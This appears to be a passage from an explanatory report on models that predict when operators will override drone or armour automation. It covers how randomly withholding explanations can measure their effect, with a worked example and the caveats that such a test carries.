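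Akash and colleagues acknowledge a form of this problem in their armour experiment. They fitted their model to people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission, then used it to control a display that sometimes changed rapidly between decisions. They suggest retraining it on data from changing displays. For Flip-Team, Banik and Hovakimyan leave open how to model a propensity that changes as the operator gains experience with the system.

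Engineers can measure the effect of a response by withholding it at random in some cases. Suppose a model predicts a 30 percent chance of an override in each of 1,000 cases, and the software explains the drone's action in 800 of them. If operators override in 60 of the 200 cases without an explanation and in 96 of the 800 with one, the rates are 30 and 12 percent. The explanation prevents about 18 overrides per 100 cases, give or take seven. The 30 percent rate without an explanation matches the prediction, which shows that the model is still well calibrated. Reviewers would then have to judge how many of the prevented overrides would have been correct.

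Leaving some cases without a response, like permitting overrides at random, is suitable only where a mistake would do little harm. Jiang and colleagues similarly included sessions without alerts for comparison, but each session lasted only 10 minutes. A squadron would have to leave some cases without a response for as long as it used the model, because its pilots would keep adapting to the software.
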